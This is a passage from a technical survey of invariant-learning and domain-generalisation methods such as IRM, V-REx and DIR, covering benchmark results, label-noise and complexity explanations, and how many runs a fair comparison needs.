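| Frozen Bonsai features, two rounds | 78.2% ± 2.6 | 78.0% ± 2.1 | 77.9% ± 2.7 |

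On Colored MNIST, ERM still relies on colour when shape is available, so the penalty can help. On Camelyon17, the richer features alone account for the improvement. The number of rounds also needs tuning, since a third round lowered ERM's accuracy on the frozen features to 72.9%.

Chen, Huang and colleagues developed a related method, FeAT, which also builds features in rounds. Its objective sums the losses on groups of examples meant for learning new features and groups meant for retaining features already learned.

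Another experiment by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou shows that better optimisation would not be enough. They started six methods from a network that had learned only shape, and applied the largest penalty weight in their search. Accuracy fell as training moved the network towards colour. If the correct solution had been the minimum of the objective, training should have stayed near it. Comparing the objective's value for the shape-only network and the trained network would show whether the problem lies in the optimiser or the objective. It lies in the optimiser if the shape-only network has the lower value, and in the objective if it has the higher value.

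Batch size can change the ranking of methods. Earlier experiments on Colored MNIST usually used all 50,000 training images for each update. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues instead used batches of 1,024 and measured average accuracy over 19 test environments, with rates of mismatched colours from 5% to 95%. IRMv1 improved from 67.1% to 68.3% and V-REx from 67.4% to 68.4%. A variant called IRMv0, which penalises the gradient for the whole classifier instead of a single multiplier, improved from 65.4% to 68.4%, which brought it about level with IRMv1. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the randomness of small batches helps training escape poor solutions.

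### Robustness to wrong labels

Some gains may come from resisting label noise. Qiao and Low study a linear classifier with many more inputs than training examples. Such a classifier can use irrelevant inputs to memorise every exception to a rule. Gradient descent tends towards the classifier with the smallest weights, and memorising an exception makes the weights larger.

Suppose the spurious feature matches the true label for a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, and a share $\eta$ of the labels are then flipped at random. A classifier based on the invariant feature has to memorise $n\eta$ exceptions. One based on the spurious feature has to memorise $n[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta]$, which is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more. With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.9$, the difference is 100 exceptions when the labels are clean and 50 when a quarter are wrong. Noise therefore reduces the advantage of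 the invariant feature. If the spurious feature is also simpler to use, ERM can produce a classifier that relies on it instead.

On Colored MNIST, ERM was competitive with almost no label noise but fell behind IRM and V-REx as the noise increased. Qiao and Low tested this explanation on photographs, using a pretrained ResNet-50 and choosing models on validation data from the test distribution. The table gives the gain over ERM in worst-group accuracy. In the versions marked with a plus sign, the two training environments mix the groups in slightly different proportions, while in the others each group is its own environment.

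| Dataset | IRM's gain, clean labels / 10% noise | V-REx's gain, clean labels / 10% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds+ | −3.0 / −1.3 | −3.2 / +2.0 |
| CelebA+ | +3.7 / −3.0 | +2.2 / +4.5 |
| Waterbirds | +0.3 / −2.6 | +0.7 / −2.2 |
| CelebA | −0.1 / −3.8 | +1.2 / −2.9 |

The gains increase with noise in only three of the eight comparisons, which suggests that robustness to noise is not their main source. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need fewer training steps and so have less opportunity to memorise. They also note that the strength of the spurious correlation differs by less than two percentage points between the environments of the plus versions, so an invariance method has little variation to use.

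Label noise could plausibly explain part of the gains on the original Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are flipped. It can't explain DIR's gain on Spurious-Motif, because the motif always determines the label there.

### Limits on model complexity

A penalty may also help by keeping the model simple. *Finding lost DG* (Li, Gouk and Hospedales, 2022) proves an upper bound on the expected error in new environments. The bound is the sum of the training error, two measures of how well the model class can fit random labels, and allowances for chance. One of these measures shrinks only as the number of environments grows, so overfitting is a greater danger when the test environment is new. With three environments and 90% confidence, one of the allowances alone is $3\sqrt{\ln(40)/6}\approx2.35$, while the loss in the theorem can't exceed 1. The bound supports preferring simpler models,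 but it doesn't predict any particular accuracy.

One study trained small two-layer networks on frozen ResNet-18 features with eight methods, including ERM, IRM and V-REx, using five random settings for each. It calculated each network's complexity from the size of its weights. Across the methods, accuracy in new environments varied with complexity. Checkpoints saved every 300 steps from a single ERM run covered a similar range of complexity and accuracy, with accuracy on PACS varying by about six percentage points.

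This is a correlation, and the experiment didn't hold complexity fixed while changing the method. A further experiment could do so by adjusting ERM's weight decay and stopping time until its complexity matched a penalised model's. If the penalised model were still more accurate, complexity couldn't be the whole reason. Complexity almost certainly isn't the whole reason on Colored MNIST, because colour is both simpler than shape and more predictive in training, so simplifying a model would push it towards using colour.

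Galstyan and colleagues found another way a larger network can do worse, using a version of Colored MNIST in which every environment has its own colours. As they widened the network, it fitted the training environments better, but its features differed more between training and unseen environments. They trained these networks with a penalty that removes information about the environment from the features, so the result may not apply to IRM or V-REx.

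### A fair comparison

A fair test on Spurious-Motif requires running ERM, IRM, V-REx and DIR on all three backbones and tuning each combination separately at each bias level. Training ERM on balanced data as well would show how much accuracy each backbone loses because of the spurious correlation.

A fair comparison needs equal search budgets, because a longer search produces higher scores by chance. Suppose all settings are equally good and runs vary with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. On average, the best of 20 runs scores 4.3 points above the mean, and the best of five scores 2.7 points above. If researchers report the same scores they used to choose the run, the method with the longer search appears 1.6 points better. The search for IRM and V-REx should include the step at which the penalty starts, and the search for ERM should include its own regularisation and training length.

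IRM and V-REx also need environments that really differ, while DIR can use the same graphs without environment labels. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring how much the environments differ before attributing poor results to the optimiser. For each feature, their diagnostic takes the difference between its highest and lowest correlation with the label across environments, then reports the median over all features. On Colored MNIST, colour's correlation with the label is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other, a difference of 0.2. The difference for shape is zero. The median could miss a single spurious feature among many stable ones, so the largest differences are worth reporting too.

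Repeating the experiment with shuffled environment labels would show whether the gain comes from comparing environments. If the penalty helps just as much with shuffled labels, it must be acting as ordinary regularisation. IRM's gain of 1.2 to 1.6 points on Spurious-Motif comes from ordinary regularisation, since its groups there were random.

Researchers also have to state the selection rule before seeing the results. Li and colleagues favour leave-one-environment-out validation. With linear classifiers on frozen features from an image transformer, this rule gave 45.4% accuracy on TerraIncognita and 74.3% on PACS, compared with 38.8% and 70.6% for validation on environments seen in training. On VLCS, the two rules were within 0.1 points of each other. Leave-one-environment-out validation doesn't suit data with only two training environments, such as the original Colored MNIST.

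One test environment is not enough to rank these methods. Using full-batch training on Colored MNIST, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues found that IRM Games, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them, beat Fishr and IRMv1 when 90% of the test colours were mismatched. When fewer than 40% were mismatched, the order reversed.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Random starting weights and batch order make results vary between runs. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of one method's accuracy and $\delta$ the true gain. To detect that gain with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each method needs about

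$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. The number 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. With $s=2.3$ points, close to the spread implied by Miao and colleagues' results for DIR and ERM on GIN at the strongest bias, a 2-point gain requires $2\times7.85\times5.29/4\approx20.8$, or 21 runs per method. The next table applies the same approximation to other numbers of runs.

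| Runs per method | Gain detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as in DomainBed | 5.3 points | 19% |
| 5, the minimum in Wu and colleagues' DIR paper | 4.1 | 28% |
| 10, as in Miao and colleagues' GSAT paper | 2.9 | 49% |
| 21 | 2.0 | 80% |

The approximation is slightly optimistic for small numbers of runs, because it treats the standard deviation as known.

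Showing that a gain changes with the backbone takes more runs, because it requires comparing four averages, two for each gain. Detecting a 2-point difference between gains takes 42 runs for each combination of method and backbone. DIR's gain fell by 7.2 points, from 6.26 on the Local Extremum GNN to −0.96 on GIN. With five runs per method on the Local Extremum GNN and ten on GIN, and assuming a standard deviation of 2.3 points throughout, the standard error of this change is about 1.8 points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

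Reducing the variation between runs can take less computation than adding runs. On Camelyon17, ordinary ERM has a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so detecting a 2-point gain would require 377 runs per method. With frozen Bonsai features, the standard deviation is 2.6 points and 27 runs per method would be enough. Pairing runs by giving both methods the same starting weights and data order also helps if their results are then positively correlated. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed.

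The full Spurious-Motif comparison is feasible. Four methods, three backbones and three bias levels make 36 combinations. With 20 search trials and 42 final runs for each, the total is 2,232 training runs, compared with the 58,000 models in DomainBed's study. However, repeated runs measure only the variation within one laboratory's procedure, so more of them wouldn't explain the 5-point differences between two laboratories' GSAT results on GIN.
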